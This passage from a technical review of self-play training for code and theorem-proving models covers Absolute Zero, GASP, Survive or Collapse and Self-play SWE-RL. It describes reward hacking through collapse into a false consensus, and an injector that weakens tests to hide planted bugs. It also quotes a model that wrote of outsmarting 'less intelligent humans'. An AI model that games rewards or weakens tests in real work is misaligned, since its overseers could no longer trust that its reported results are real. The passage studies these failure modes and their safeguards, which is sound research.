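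This repair is sensible, but the experiments did not test it, because Alice was so much weaker than Bob that the researchers left the target at 10 throughout. The repair also relies on the solve rate as a sign that a puzzle can teach something, but a solve rate of 30% can come from luck. Suppose P takes a single digit as input, and Q differs from P on three of the ten digits, which Alice has hidden behind hashes. If Bob cannot run code, it can only guess, and will be right about 30% of the time. At that rate the puzzle scores 7, and the correct answers that go into Bob's training set are lucky guesses.

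### Adding programs that do the same thing

In the original game, P and Q always differ, so Bob learns to look for differences but never has to recognise that two programs are equivalent. Programmers often need to recognise equivalence, for example when they rewrite a function to make it faster and want to know whether it still does the same job. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026), by Poon Tsz Nok and Miceli Barone, therefore adds rounds in which Alice has to write a Q equivalent to P. Bob doesn't know which kind of round it is and has to say whether the programs are equivalent.

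No number of matching outputs can show that two programs never differ, so Alice needs a proof, which is why the researchers moved from Python to Haskell. A Haskell function's result depends only on its inputs. Liquid Haskell, an extension of the language, lets a programmer attach logical conditions to types, such as requiring a whole number to be greater than zero, and checks them automatically with a solver for logical formulas.

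Such a condition can be that two functions agree on every input. For example, P might compute x + x and Q might compute 2 × x. Alice writes a lemma, a small extra function whose type states that the two results are equal for every whole number x. Liquid Haskell translates both definitions into logic and unfolds them, which leaves the formula x + x = 2 × x. Its solver confirms that this holds for all whole numbers, and the harness accepts the pair. The proof shows only that Q agrees with P, so if P has a bug, Q has it too.

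Other proofs need induction. One Haskell function can reverse a list by reversing everything after the first element and then putting that element at the end. Another can go through the list once and place each element in front of those it has already handled. A programmer can see that both reverse the list, but unfolding the definitions alone does not prove it, because a list can have any length. Induction proves it by carrying the result from shorter lists to longer ones.

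Few of Alice's proofs succeeded. The researchers used a model with 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and ran seven rounds with 500 programs in each, asking for an equivalent variant about half the time. Out of roughly 1,750 attempts at each kind of pair, 34 equivalent pairs (1.94%) and 903 inequivalent pairs (51.6%) passed the check. An equivalent Q without a valid proof counts as a failure, so the equivalent pairs that pass are those that are easy to prove. Liquid Haskell also has trouble with programs that may not finish and with functions that have no result for some inputs. For example, the program for the second-largest number has no result for a list like `[4, 4]`, which contains only one distinct number.

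### A game that "no" can nearly win

The new rules also changed Bob's task. In the Python game Bob must name a diverging input, which the harness can run, but in the Haskell game it only answers yes or no. This makes hash puzzles harmless, because Bob can see the odd branch and correctly answer "no" without finding the secret input. But Bob can also be right through bad reasoning, and its training set includes every correct answer regardless of how Bob reached it.

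With so few equivalent pairs, a Bob that always answered "no" would have been right on 93% of the verified pairs in the seventh round, where 113 of 122 were inequivalent. Poon and Miceli Barone tested Bob on new puzzles from that round's Alice. Bob's accuracy rose from 87.57% to 91.34% on programs from the training set and from 88.24% to 88.79% on held-out programs. If those puzzles had a similar share of inequivalent pairs, the trained Bob did no better than one that always answered "no".

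Alice got somewhat better at its task. The average difficulty of its puzzles for the untrained Bob rose from 0.50 to 1.18 out of 10. But the median difficulty for inequivalent pairs stayed at zero in every round, so Bob solved at least half of these puzzles on every attempt. A small number of hard ones raised the average.

*EquiBench*, an outside benchmark by Wei, Cao and colleagues, gives a better idea of what Bob learned. It contains 2,400 pairs of programs in four languages and six categories. Half of the pairs are equivalent, so always answering "no" scores 50%. Training raised Bob's accuracy by up to 13.3 points, with the largest gains in Python categories, although Bob had trained only on Haskell. Bob reached 69.8% on pairs that differ in variable names and 57.4% on pairs that use different algorithms. In the three categories of low-level code (C, assembly and programs for graphics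 processors), it stayed between 50% and 52%, about the same as guessing. Haskell manages memory automatically, so the training had included nothing like the details that matter in those programs.

### What the proofs contributed

To test whether the equivalent pairs mattered, the researchers repeated the training with different mixes. One run used no equivalent pairs. Another devoted 96% of its attempts to them, which produced roughly equal numbers of equivalent and inequivalent pairs but far fewer pairs in total. A third run used no equivalent pairs and only 40 programs a round, to match that smaller total. The last three columns give Bob's accuracy in percent on the Python categories of EquiBench.

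| Attempts at equivalent pairs | Equivalent pairs verified | Inequivalent pairs verified | Different algorithm | Different variable names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 | 903 | 57.4 | 69.8 | 55.9 |
| None | 0 | 1,839 | 54.0 | 61.4 | 54.5 |
| 96% | 62 | 78 | 55.5 | 63.2 | 54.7 |
| None, fewer programs | 0 | 156 | 53.3 | 65.8 | 53.7 |

In the first two rows, Bob did better in all three categories with the 34 equivalent pairs, by 8.4 points in one, even though that run used half as much data overall. The researchers conclude that proofs of equivalence are "uniquely responsible" for the model's reasoning abilities. The last two rows, which compare runs with similar amounts of data, are weaker evidence for this. The run with equivalent pairs was ahead by 2.2 points and 1.0 point in two categories and behind by 2.6 in the third. The researchers warn that these two runs were small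 and may not be representative.

A simpler possible explanation for the gain is that equivalent pairs made Bob less likely to answer "no" by default. Without them, every correct answer in Bob's training set is "no", and Bob may just learn to give that answer. A few dozen pairs with the answer "yes" could weaken this tendency without teaching Bob anything about how programs work. The scores for renamed variables fit this explanation. Of the two runs without equivalent pairs, the one with twelve times as much data did worse. Bob never trains on Alice's proofs, which only certify that the pairs are equivalent. Equivalent pairs from a simpler source, such as a tool that renames variables, might therefore have worked as well, but none of the runs used them.

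The players also became better at writing Haskell. On a Haskell version of MBPP, pass@1 rose from 26.7% to 36.9% for Bob and to 34.3% for Alice. Here the equivalent pairs seem to have made little difference. The run without them, which had twice as many verified pairs, reached 38.8% for Bob and 39.3% for Alice. Fewer of the trained models' programs failed to compile, so part of the improvement probably came from practice with a language that the original model wrote badly.

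## Absolute Zero and the causes of collapse

The semantic inequivalence game takes its original programs from a dataset, whereas *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses no such dataset. A single language model writes the programs, turns them into tasks and attempts the tasks, while a Python executor (a system that runs code) supplies the correct answers. The model improved at both programming and mathematics. In later experiments with such games, training without a data gate destroyed abilities that the model had at the start. In long runs, the proposer drifted towards valid tasks that taught the solver little, even with reliable checking.

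### Three tasks from one program

Every task starts from a program, an input and the output that the program gives on that input. The solver sees part of this triplet and has to work out the rest. Suppose the program returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, the input is `[5, 5, 3]` and the output is 3. The model can turn this into three kinds of task:

- **Predict the output** (deduction). The solver reads the program and `[5, 5, 3]` and has to answer 3.
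- **Find an input** (abduction). The solver reads the program and the output 3 and has to name a list that produces it. `[9, 3]` is as good an answer as `[5, 5, 3]`, because the executor runs the program on the solver's list and compares only the outputs.
- **Write the program** (induction). The proposer takes an existing program and writes ten inputs and a short message about it, and the executor computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and five of the pairs. Its program must also give the right outputs on the five hidden pairs, which catches programs that merely list the answers shown.

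When the solver predicts outputs or finds inputs, the program serves as its own specification. If the proposer's program fails to remove duplicates as intended and returns 5 for `[5, 5, 3]`, then 5 is the correct answer. Checking is easy because the executor only has to run the program, whatever it was meant to do. But this also means that two of the three tasks train the solver to understand code, and only induction trains it to write code from a description. The proposer's message is not checked, so a wrong description can mislead the solver.

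Before a task enters training, the executor checks that its program runs without errors, returns something and gives the same output when run twice. It also rejects programs that use certain Python modules, including those for random numbers, dates and hashing. The ban on hashing modules makes it harder to write puzzles like the one that could stall the inequivalence game, although a model could still write a hash function from scratch.

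Absolute Zero starts from one program, which returns its input unchanged. Whenever the model proposes a task that involves predicting a program's output or finding an input, its prompt includes six earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. The system stores every valid task, whatever reward it earns, and reuses stored tasks when the model proposes too few new ones. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, because the models had already been trained on huge amounts of human text and code.

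### What the proposer earns

The solver attempts each new task eight times, and the proposer's reward depends on the solve rate:

- 0, if the solver always or never succeeds
- 1 − solve rate, otherwise

The proposer therefore earns 0.75 for a task that the solver solves in 2 of 8 attempts, and 0.125 for one that it solves in 7 of 8. The proposer loses 1 point for an invalid task. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, loses 0.5 for a wrong one and loses 1 for an answer in the wrong format. The training method resembles GRPO, but it compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task, instead of with the rewards for other answers to the same question.

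On average, the proposer gets the highest reward from tasks that the solver solves about one time in four. If the solver has a chance q of success at each of its eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)^8, which is highest, at about 0.65, when q is about 26%. The reward for a single task is highest, at 0.875, when the solver succeeds exactly once in eight attempts. But a solver with a one-in-eight chance of success at each attempt will fail all eight about 34% of the time, and the proposer then gets nothing. The 26% is close to the 30% that Miceli Barone and colleagues suggested for their game but did not test.

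Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward for unsolved tasks, which removes the incentive to set impossible ones. Self-play SWE-RL, a later method for planting and repairing bugs, penalises unsolved tasks. But lucky guesses count as successes in Absolute Zero, as they do in the inequivalence game, so a task whose program returns only true or false can give the proposer a reward of about 0.5 without teaching the solver anything.

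### How much the model improved

Zhao and colleagues trained several models and tested them on six mathematical benchmarks and three programming ones: HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | Programming, before | Programming, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
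| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

Averaged over both subjects, the 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 50.4%, 1.8 points more than the best comparable model trained on human-made tasks. In programming alone, the lead was 0.3 points, equivalent to about one or two exercises on HumanEval+. The comparison may also overstate Absolute Zero's lead. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released model came from a single training run, and that its developers picked the version that did best on their evaluation benchmarks.

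The gains in mathematics are larger and harder to explain, since none of the benchmarks' problems appeared in training. Zhao and colleagues report a gain of 15.2 points for Absolute Zero, compared with an average of 0.65 for six models that other researchers had trained on human-made programming tasks. But four of those six started from a version of Qwen2.5 that its developers had already trained to follow instructions and that already scored 37.0% in mathematics. Part of Absolute Zero's gain may come from teaching a raw model to reason and answer in an orderly way. The two comparison models that started from the same raw coding model as Absolute Zero gained more than the average, at 3.6 and 4.6 points, but still far less than Absolute Zero.

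Training the proposer contributed little. Zhao and colleagues repeated the training of the general 7-billion-parameter model, but updated it only on its work as a solver. Its overall score rose from 39.8% to 45.4%, compared with 46.8% when they trained both roles, so 5.6 of the 7 points of improvement came without rewarding the proposer for difficulty. The score was lower still when the proposer no longer saw earlier tasks (43.8%) or when the model practised only output prediction (43.3%). Most of the benefit seems to come from varied practice with reliable answers, and only a small part from the contest between the roles.

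### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of training, the Llama model's plan for a new task called for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They report several such cases and conclude that systems of this kind still need human oversight.

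The proposer's instructions partly explain the example. The model was told to write a program that demands deep reasoning from a "test subject", in a task described as an IQ test, so a plan to baffle the reader roughly follows the instructions. Nothing in them calls for contempt for humans. Zhao and colleagues print only one example, do not report how often such text appears, and do not compare the trained model with the untrained one. The example therefore shows that such text can appear during self-play, but gives little reason to think that self-play caused it.

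### Removing the data gate

Absolute Zero combines a data gate with rewards based on the executor's answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Survive or Collapse* to find out which keeps training stable. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion parameters), only to predict the outputs of Python programs. One model again played both roles, and GRPO compared 16 answers to each task.

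Two rewards were tried for the solver. The grounded reward gives credit to answers that match the executor's output. The self-consistency reward doesn't use the executor. It scores each answer by the fraction of the 16 answers that match it, so an answer that appears ten times scores 10/16, or 0.625.

The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solve rate over eight attempts. In the grounded version, an attempt counted as a success if it matched the executor's output. In the ungrounded version, it had to match the output the proposer had claimed for the program.

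With the gate on, a task entered training only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, the system accepted any proposal it could read as a task. The table shows the final accuracy for the seven combinations tested, on Python and on a small artificial language the researchers built as a control.

| Proposer scored against | Solver scored against | Data gate | Python | Small language |
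|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Executor | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Executor | Agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Executor | Executor | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Executor | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Executor | Agreement | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, the model predicted about 14% of the Python outputs correctly. Accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% in all three runs with the gate and ended below 1% in all four without it. Finding inputs and writing code, which the model had not practised, also improved in every gated run and collapsed in every run without the gate.

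The most surprising result came from the run in which neither role was scored against the executor. The solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself, yet it reached 67%, four points below the fully grounded run. The proposer even had an incentive to cheat. It could earn the full reward by writing the program for the second-largest number and claiming that `[5, 5, 3]` gives 7, because the solver would hardly ever answer 7. Training succeeded anyway, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the proposer's reward makes little difference as long as the tasks remain valid.

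### Collapse into agreement

When the solver is rewarded for agreement among its answers, a common mistake can replace the correct answer. Suppose the solver has to predict what a correct program for finding the second-largest distinct number returns on `[5, 5, 3]`. Ten of its 16 answers are 5 and six are 3. Each answer's reward is the share of answers that match it, so each wrong answer earns 0.625 and each right one 0.375. GRPO gives the wrong answers an advantage of about +0.77 and the right ones about −1.29, so the next update makes the correct answer less likely. Once all 16 answers are 5, they all earn the maximum reward and every advantage is zero, so the reward can no longer move the model back to 3.

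Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's real accuracy from its self-consistency reward. In both runs that used an agreement reward without a gate, the difference rose to about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the model's answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. This is reward hacking, and it requires no intent to deceive, because giving the same answer every time is the easiest way to score well. Methods that check tests by a majority vote among programs run a similar risk.

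The gate doesn't check whether an answer is right, so it is less obvious why it prevents the problem. A plausible explanation is that separate attempts to trace a working program tend to reach its true output, so agreement and accuracy rise together. A program that crashes has no output, so the answers can agree only on a habitual guess. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, faulty tasks earned higher rewards than clean ones. An agreement reward therefore doesn't reduce the influence of bad data, and can make it the most highly rewarded part of the training set.

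### Programs without one right answer

Scoring the solver against the executor did not prevent collapse in the Python runs either. Without the gate, the proposer began to write programs whose printed result depends on details outside the code. For example, a Python program can put the words "red", "green" and "blue" into a set, which has no fixed order, and then turn the set into a list. The order of the list can change each time Python starts. The executor records one order as the right answer, and the solver cannot predict which. Other programs depended on how Python displays decimal numbers or on side effects, which are changes a program makes besides returning a value. As these programs filled the training set, the reward depended less and less on whether the solver had reasoned well.

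Running a program twice in separate processes catches many of these cases. The check that Zhao and colleagues published for Absolute Zero calls the function twice within the same Python process, where the order of a set of words usually stays the same, so it could miss the example above.

The proposer's reward probably made the collapse worse. The formula, as Pu and colleagues write it, makes no exception for tasks that nobody solves, so an unpredictable program gets the maximum reward of 1. Absolute Zero would give the same program 0 if all eight attempts failed. Pu and colleagues' results support their conclusion that no reward they tested was enough without the gate, but they did not test Absolute Zero's own reward. Setting the reward for unsolved tasks to zero might have slowed or prevented the collapse in the runs where the executor scored both roles.

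The paper also reports no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. This hardly matters for the main result, because the gap between 67% and less than 1% is very large and appears in every comparison, but it matters more for the smaller differences.

### A language without ambiguity

The small language helped the researchers separate the two causes of collapse. It has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, x and y. For example, `MAX(x, ADD(x, y))` gives 5 when x is 2 and y is 3. Every valid expression gives exactly one whole number, so ordering, decimal display and side effects can't cause disagreements about the result. The gate for this language accepts an expression only if it has a value for all 25 combinations of x and y between −2 and 2, which rules out dividing x by y.

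Before training, the model solved about 53% of the test expressions. With the gate off and a reward for agreement, its accuracy fell to 38% in one run and 18% in the other, so a false consensus can form even where every valid task has a clear answer. When the executor scored the solver instead, still with the gate off, accuracy stayed near its starting point, at 50% and 58%. This supports the view that ambiguous programs caused the corresponding collapses in Python.

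Pu and colleagues call the gate redundant in those last two runs because the language excludes ambiguous answers. It may be redundant for stability, but this is less clear for learning. When the executor scored both roles, the model reached 61% with the gate and 50% without it. The test had only 150 expressions, so chance could move any of these scores by about eight points either way. This also makes the 7-to-10-point gains in the gated runs much weaker evidence than the gains in Python.

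### When a better-informed proposer does harm

Among the Python runs with an agreement reward and no gate, training collapsed faster when the proposer was scored against the executor than when it was scored against its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver can reach a consensus more easily, so a solver already heading for a false consensus gets there sooner.

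The lesson is a useful warning that improving one role can hurt the other, but the evidence for the paradox is thin. It rests on a difference in speed between two single runs that both ended near zero. The final scores in the small language point the opposite way, with the grounded proposer's solver keeping 38% accuracy and the ungrounded proposer's only 18%. The proposed mechanism is also hard to reconcile with the finding that agreement is most beneficial on faulty tasks. Repeated runs could show whether the effect is real.

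### How many bad tasks are too many

A real gate sometimes admits faulty tasks. Pu and colleagues simulated this by admitting each rejected program with a fixed probability, the leak rate. If half of 100 proposals fail the check, a leak rate of 0.4 lets in 20 faulty tasks beside 50 valid ones, so 29% of the admitted tasks are faulty. They tried seven leak rates from 0 to 1, with neither role scored against the executor.

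Problems appeared in training at a much lower leak rate than in the test scores. At a leak rate of 0.05, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the Python output test barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 0.2, but it fell to 0.4% when the leak rate reached 0.4.

The failure did not show in a broader test that mixed output prediction with other tasks. At a leak rate of 0.4, the model scored 32.9% on this test, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, although it had almost completely lost the skill it was practising. The mixed score fell below its starting value only at a leak rate of 0.7. Developers who watched only this average could have continued a failed run without noticing.

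Pu and colleagues compare these results with a theorem by Rad and colleagues about training on fixed tasks with an imperfect checker. In that setting, learning reverses only if the checker is worse than chance. The leaky gate is better than chance at every leak rate below 1, yet the model collapsed at 0.4. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the loop between the roles, in which leaked tasks change what the proposer writes next, so it produces more bad tasks that can leak. The comparison is loose because the theorem concerns mistakes in grading answers, while the gate makes mistakes in admitting tasks.

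In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then set the leak rate to 0.05. The model scored about as well as the strict run until step 400, but at step 450 it scored 42.0% against the strict run's 67.4%, and at step 500, 48.1% against 68.6%. They conclude that loosening the gate is harmful even after training has settled. But the run with the same leak rate from the beginning ended at 66.8%. Starting the leak later may be worse, or two runs with the same settings may differ by 20 points by chance. One run of each isn't enough to tell, and the exact leak rate at which training collapses is uncertain for the same reason.

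Even with a perfect gate, the model stopped improving around step 440. The proposer supplied new problems for about 160 steps, after which the solver mostly practised on stored ones. By step 440, less than 1% of the proposer's output was entering the training set. Pu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of tasks at the right level for the solver and suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

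### Valid tasks that teach little

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the proposer in much longer runs. Their tasks were theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, so their results may not carry over fully to programming. Lean accepts or rejects every proof by fixed rules, which removes the ambiguity that ruined the Python runs. The goal was to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. The proposer was given a target that the solver had not yet proved and wrote a simpler, related theorem for the solver to practice on.

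When its reward depended only on the solve rate, the proposer drifted towards artificially complex problems. Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of these theorems, and the proposer produced more usable training material than before, but the extra practice did not help the solver prove more targets.

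A data gate cannot stop this, because the problems are valid and have correct proofs. A better estimate of the solve rate cannot stop it either, because the problems really are difficult. The reward favors difficult problems, and adding clutter is an easy way to make a problem difficult. Absolute Zero showed hints of this. Its proposer's programs became more complex over time and were slightly more convoluted than the solver's programs for the same job. Zhao and colleagues interpreted the growing complexity as a sign that the tasks were becoming more challenging, but Bailey and colleagues' results suggest that it can also be a sign of decline.

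### Self-guidance

Their remedy adds a third role, the Guide, played by a copy of the initial model. The Guide reads the proposed theorem beside its target and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the theorem is relevant to the target, has a simple conclusion and contains no unnecessary assumptions. The proposer's reward is the product of two numbers:

reward = (1 − solve rate) × Guide's score

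The first factor is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the current batch. Suppose the solver proves each of two new theorems in 2 of 8 attempts. If the Guide scores a clean one 0.9 and a cluttered one 0.1, their rewards are 0.675 and 0.075. Both rewards would be 0.75 if they depended only on the solve rate.

Bailey and colleagues started all three roles from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and ran 200 rounds. According to curves fitted to the results, the share of targets that the model would eventually solve was 7% higher with this method than with reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The method also solved almost 10% of 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved.

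The trained model also proved more targets than a version with 671 billion parameters, but the comparison is uneven. The larger model had four attempts at each theorem, while the smaller one had eight in every round, about 1,600 in total, and trained on its successes along the way.

Much of the benefit came from showing the proposer an unsolved target. With the targets but no Guide, the predicted final solve rate was 65.5%, compared with 67.1% for the full method. The researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, and this one is 1.6, so the Guide's contribution is probably real but small. With neither the Guide nor the targets, self-play was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Keeping the proposer fixed avoided the drift, but the solver soon mastered everything the proposer could write. The results were worse than with a trained proposer, even one without a Guide.

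The solver can also cause self-play to stall. Bailey and colleagues first tried a training method from the same family as GRPO, and the solver's attempts at each problem became nearly identical. It then solved each problem either every time or never, and the proposer received no reward in either case. They switched to a method that trains only on correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of at most 50%, which kept the attempts varied.

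"Self-guidance" needed substantial human help. The researchers read the problems from a long trial run, looked for flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them. They also trained the Guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because at first only about 55% of the Guide's answers had the right format. The Guide stayed fixed after that, so a proposer that trains for long enough might learn to write problems that the Guide rates highly but that don't help the solver. The researchers did not see this happen in 200 rounds.

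For programming, Bailey and colleagues suggest that the proposer could write a problem statement with unit tests. That would bring back the problem of checking whether the tests are valid, whereas Lean checks validity automatically.

### GASP

Jana and colleagues also aim the proposer at unsolved problems, but they work with programs. Their method, Guided Asymmetric Self-Play (GASP), builds on Absolute Zero and uses the same 7-billion-parameter coding model. The unsolved problems, which they call goalposts, come from LiveCodeBench. They kept 146 of 601 older contest problems. The original model, every saved version from three reinforcement learning runs, and the released Absolute Zero model had all failed to solve any of the 146 in 100 attempts. They also used a further training run to remove any problems that could still be learned directly.

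For each goalpost, the proposer writes two stepping stones:

1. It reads the goalpost and writes an easier variant, the lemma. The system accepts the lemma if the solver solves it in 30% to 70% of attempts.
2. It reads only the lemma and writes a harder variant, the lift. The system accepts the lift if the solver solves it in 10% to 50% of attempts.

Hiding the goalpost in the second step is meant to make the proposer raise the difficulty gradually from what the solver can do, instead of copying the goalpost's features. In one example, the goalpost is to find how far a man in iron armour can walk through a grid in which magnets hold him in place. The lemma is to find the largest connected open area in a grid with walls, and the lift also allows diagonal connections.

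If p is the solve rate, an accepted lemma earns [4p(1 − p)]^5, which is highest when p is 50%. An accepted lift earns 10p × [(1 − p)/0.9]^9, which is highest when p is 10%. Anything outside the accepted range loses 0.5. The table compares these rewards with the earlier rules.

| Solve rate | Absolute Zero | *Survive or Collapse*, as written | GASP lemma | GASP lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
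| 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

GASP keeps Absolute Zero's checks for errors, unsafe code and changing outputs. It also compares each proposal's text and code numerically with those of earlier proposals, and rejects it if it is too similar to one of them. Without this filter, some runs produced little variety, and results differed much more from run to run.

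The researchers tested the trained models on 216 newer LiveCodeBench problems. The table gives pass@1 and pass@20 as percentages. Pass@20 is the chance that at least one of 20 attempts is correct. The figures are averages over three runs, except those for the original model and Absolute Zero.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.55 | 29.68 |
| Absolute Zero | 17.49 | 31.15 |
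| GASP | 18.26 | 33.69 |
| Reinforcement learning on real problems | 18.91 | 33.10 |
| GASP and real problems | 19.93 | 34.46 |

GASP solved about five or six more problems than Absolute Zero, measured by pass@20. GASP matched ordinary training on real problems, and combining the two did best. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because for each run the researchers chose the saved version with the best pass@20 on the same 216 problems used for the reported scores.

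Across the three runs, GASP solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once in 100 attempts. Absolute Zero solved none, but this isn't evidence against it because the researchers had used its failures to select the goalposts. Goalposts solved by one saved version of GASP were often unsolved by the next, and some successes may have been lucky hits on problems that always had a tiny chance of being solved. Still, ordinary reinforcement learning on the goalposts alone solved none, and a version of GASP that skipped the intermediate step and went straight to hard variants solved only 2. Skipping that step made less difference on the benchmark, where this version reached a pass@20 of 33.37%.

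GASP has no equivalent of the Guide, so nothing checks that a lemma or a lift leads towards its goalpost. Jana and colleagues found that the proposer often borrowed a problem's story without its main idea, and that it tended to make problems harder by adding more conditions, much as the proposer in the Lean experiments added more alternatives. Their runs lasted only about 50 rounds, too few to show whether the goalposts alone would prevent the decline that Bailey and colleagues saw in longer training.

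## Planting and repairing bugs: Self-play SWE-RL

A proposer can damage working code instead of inventing a whole task. The original code guarantees that a repair exists. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) trained two neural networks against each other in this way. In this system, called BugLab, a selector planted a small bug in a Python function, such as a wrong variable or a `<` in place of a `>`, and a detector had to find and fix it. The selector learned to plant the bugs that the detector handled worst. The best detector located and repaired 26.4% of 2,374 real bugs, compared with 20.0% for one trained on a fixed set of random bugs. But when it searched public Python packages, only 19 of 1,000 warnings pointed to real bugs. BugLab never ran the code, so some of the planted "bugs" did not change what the program did. The researchers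 also found that the selector's bugs were "hard to find, but not necessarily realistic".

Self-play SWE-RL (SWE stands for software engineering) applies the idea to whole software projects and runs the code. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a language model only a sandboxed repository, which is an isolated environment containing a project's code and history and the software the project needs to run. The model has to work out which tests the project has and how to run them. The same model acts as both the injector, which plants bugs, and the solver, which repairs them.

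### Hiding a bug

The injector explores the repository with a command line and an editor, and then submits five files:

- a script that runs a selection of the project's tests
- a list of the test files involved
- a parser, which turns the output of the tests into a list of passes and failures
- a patch (a file of edits) that puts the bug into the code
- a second patch that removes or weakens tests, so that they no longer catch the bug

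Suppose a project for sports results has a correct function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and one of its tests requires that `[5, 5, 3]` gives 3. The injector deletes the lines that remove duplicates, and the test fails. The injector then weakens the test to require only that `[5, 5, 3]` gives some number. All the tests pass again, and the bug is hidden, like a bug in a real project whose tests don't cover it.

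The solver receives the damaged project and the reverse of the second patch, which restores the strict test. It also receives a fixed instruction to make the code pass. The reversed patch is the whole specification, with no description of the bug in words. Wei and colleagues tried having the model write descriptions too, but these copied the tests, made little sense or all followed the same pattern.

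To make cheating harder, the system erases the project's version history, where the solver could look up the original code. It also restores the original test files before grading, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. The solver earns 1 point if all the tests pass and loses 1 point otherwise.

The original code is the reference solution, and the project's developers wrote the tests that determine the result. The injector cannot add tests, because every test file on its list must exist in the original repository. The method therefore needs no human-written bug reports, but it depends on human work much more than Absolute Zero does.

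### Checking the bug

Before a bug reaches the solver, the system runs a series of consistency checks:

1. The listed test files exist in the original project and include every file that the second patch changes.
2. The parser reads the test output reliably.
3. On the original code, the script produces at least a set number of passing tests.
4. The bug changes at least a set number of code files.
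5. With the bug in place, at least a set number of those tests fail.
6. After the second patch, some of the failing tests pass.
7. For each file that the bug changes, undoing the changes to that file alone makes at least one failing test pass.

The fifth check rules out BugLab's harmless "bugs". The seventh stops the injector from reaching the required number of files by adding irrelevant edits to a bug in a single file. Wei and colleagues call this seventh check inverse mutation testing. Ordinary mutation testing damages code to see whether the tests detect the damage, whereas this check undoes part of the damage to see whether that part mattered. It also rejects any bug whose failing tests all need two files repaired at once, though such bugs could be good practice because the solver would have to understand how the files work together.

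### Failed repairs as new bugs

When the solver fails, its attempt can become the next task. Suppose the sports project also has a test that requires `[5, 3, 5]` to give 3. The solver adds a step that drops a number only when it equals the one just before it. The code now passes on `[5, 5, 3]` but still fails on `[5, 3, 5]`. The system applies this faulty repair on top of the original bug and gives the solver the result as a new task, with the same tests.

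Wei and colleagues call these higher-order bugs. Many of the injector's own bugs are missing blocks of code, which the solver has to rewrite from scratch. A failed repair is more like programmers' mistakes, because it looks reasonable and handles some cases correctly. The solver also has to untangle two sets of edits, which can make the new task harder, although a nearly complete repair could make it easier. Each bug includes at most one failed repair, because later ones would be more likely to repeat existing bugs. No experiment tested the system without higher-order bugs, so it's unclear how much they helped.

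### The injector's reward

The injector's reward depends on the solve rate s over eight attempts and on a constant a, which Wei and colleagues set to 0.8:

- −1, if the bug fails a consistency check
- −a, if the solver always or never succeeds
- 1 − (1 + a)s, otherwise

A bug that the solver repairs in 2 of 8 attempts earns 1 − 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.55. One that it repairs in 6 of 8 attempts loses 0.35. The highest reward, 0.775, goes to a bug that the solver repairs exactly once. As in Absolute Zero, aiming for that is risky, because a bug that hard often goes unrepaired, which here costs 0.8. If q is the solver's chance of success at each attempt, the injector's average reward for a valid bug is

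1 − 1.8 × [q + (1 − q)^8]

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all eight fail | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | −0.28 |
| 12.5% | 34% | 0.16 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.34 |
| 26% | 9% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 75% | almost 0% | −0.35 |

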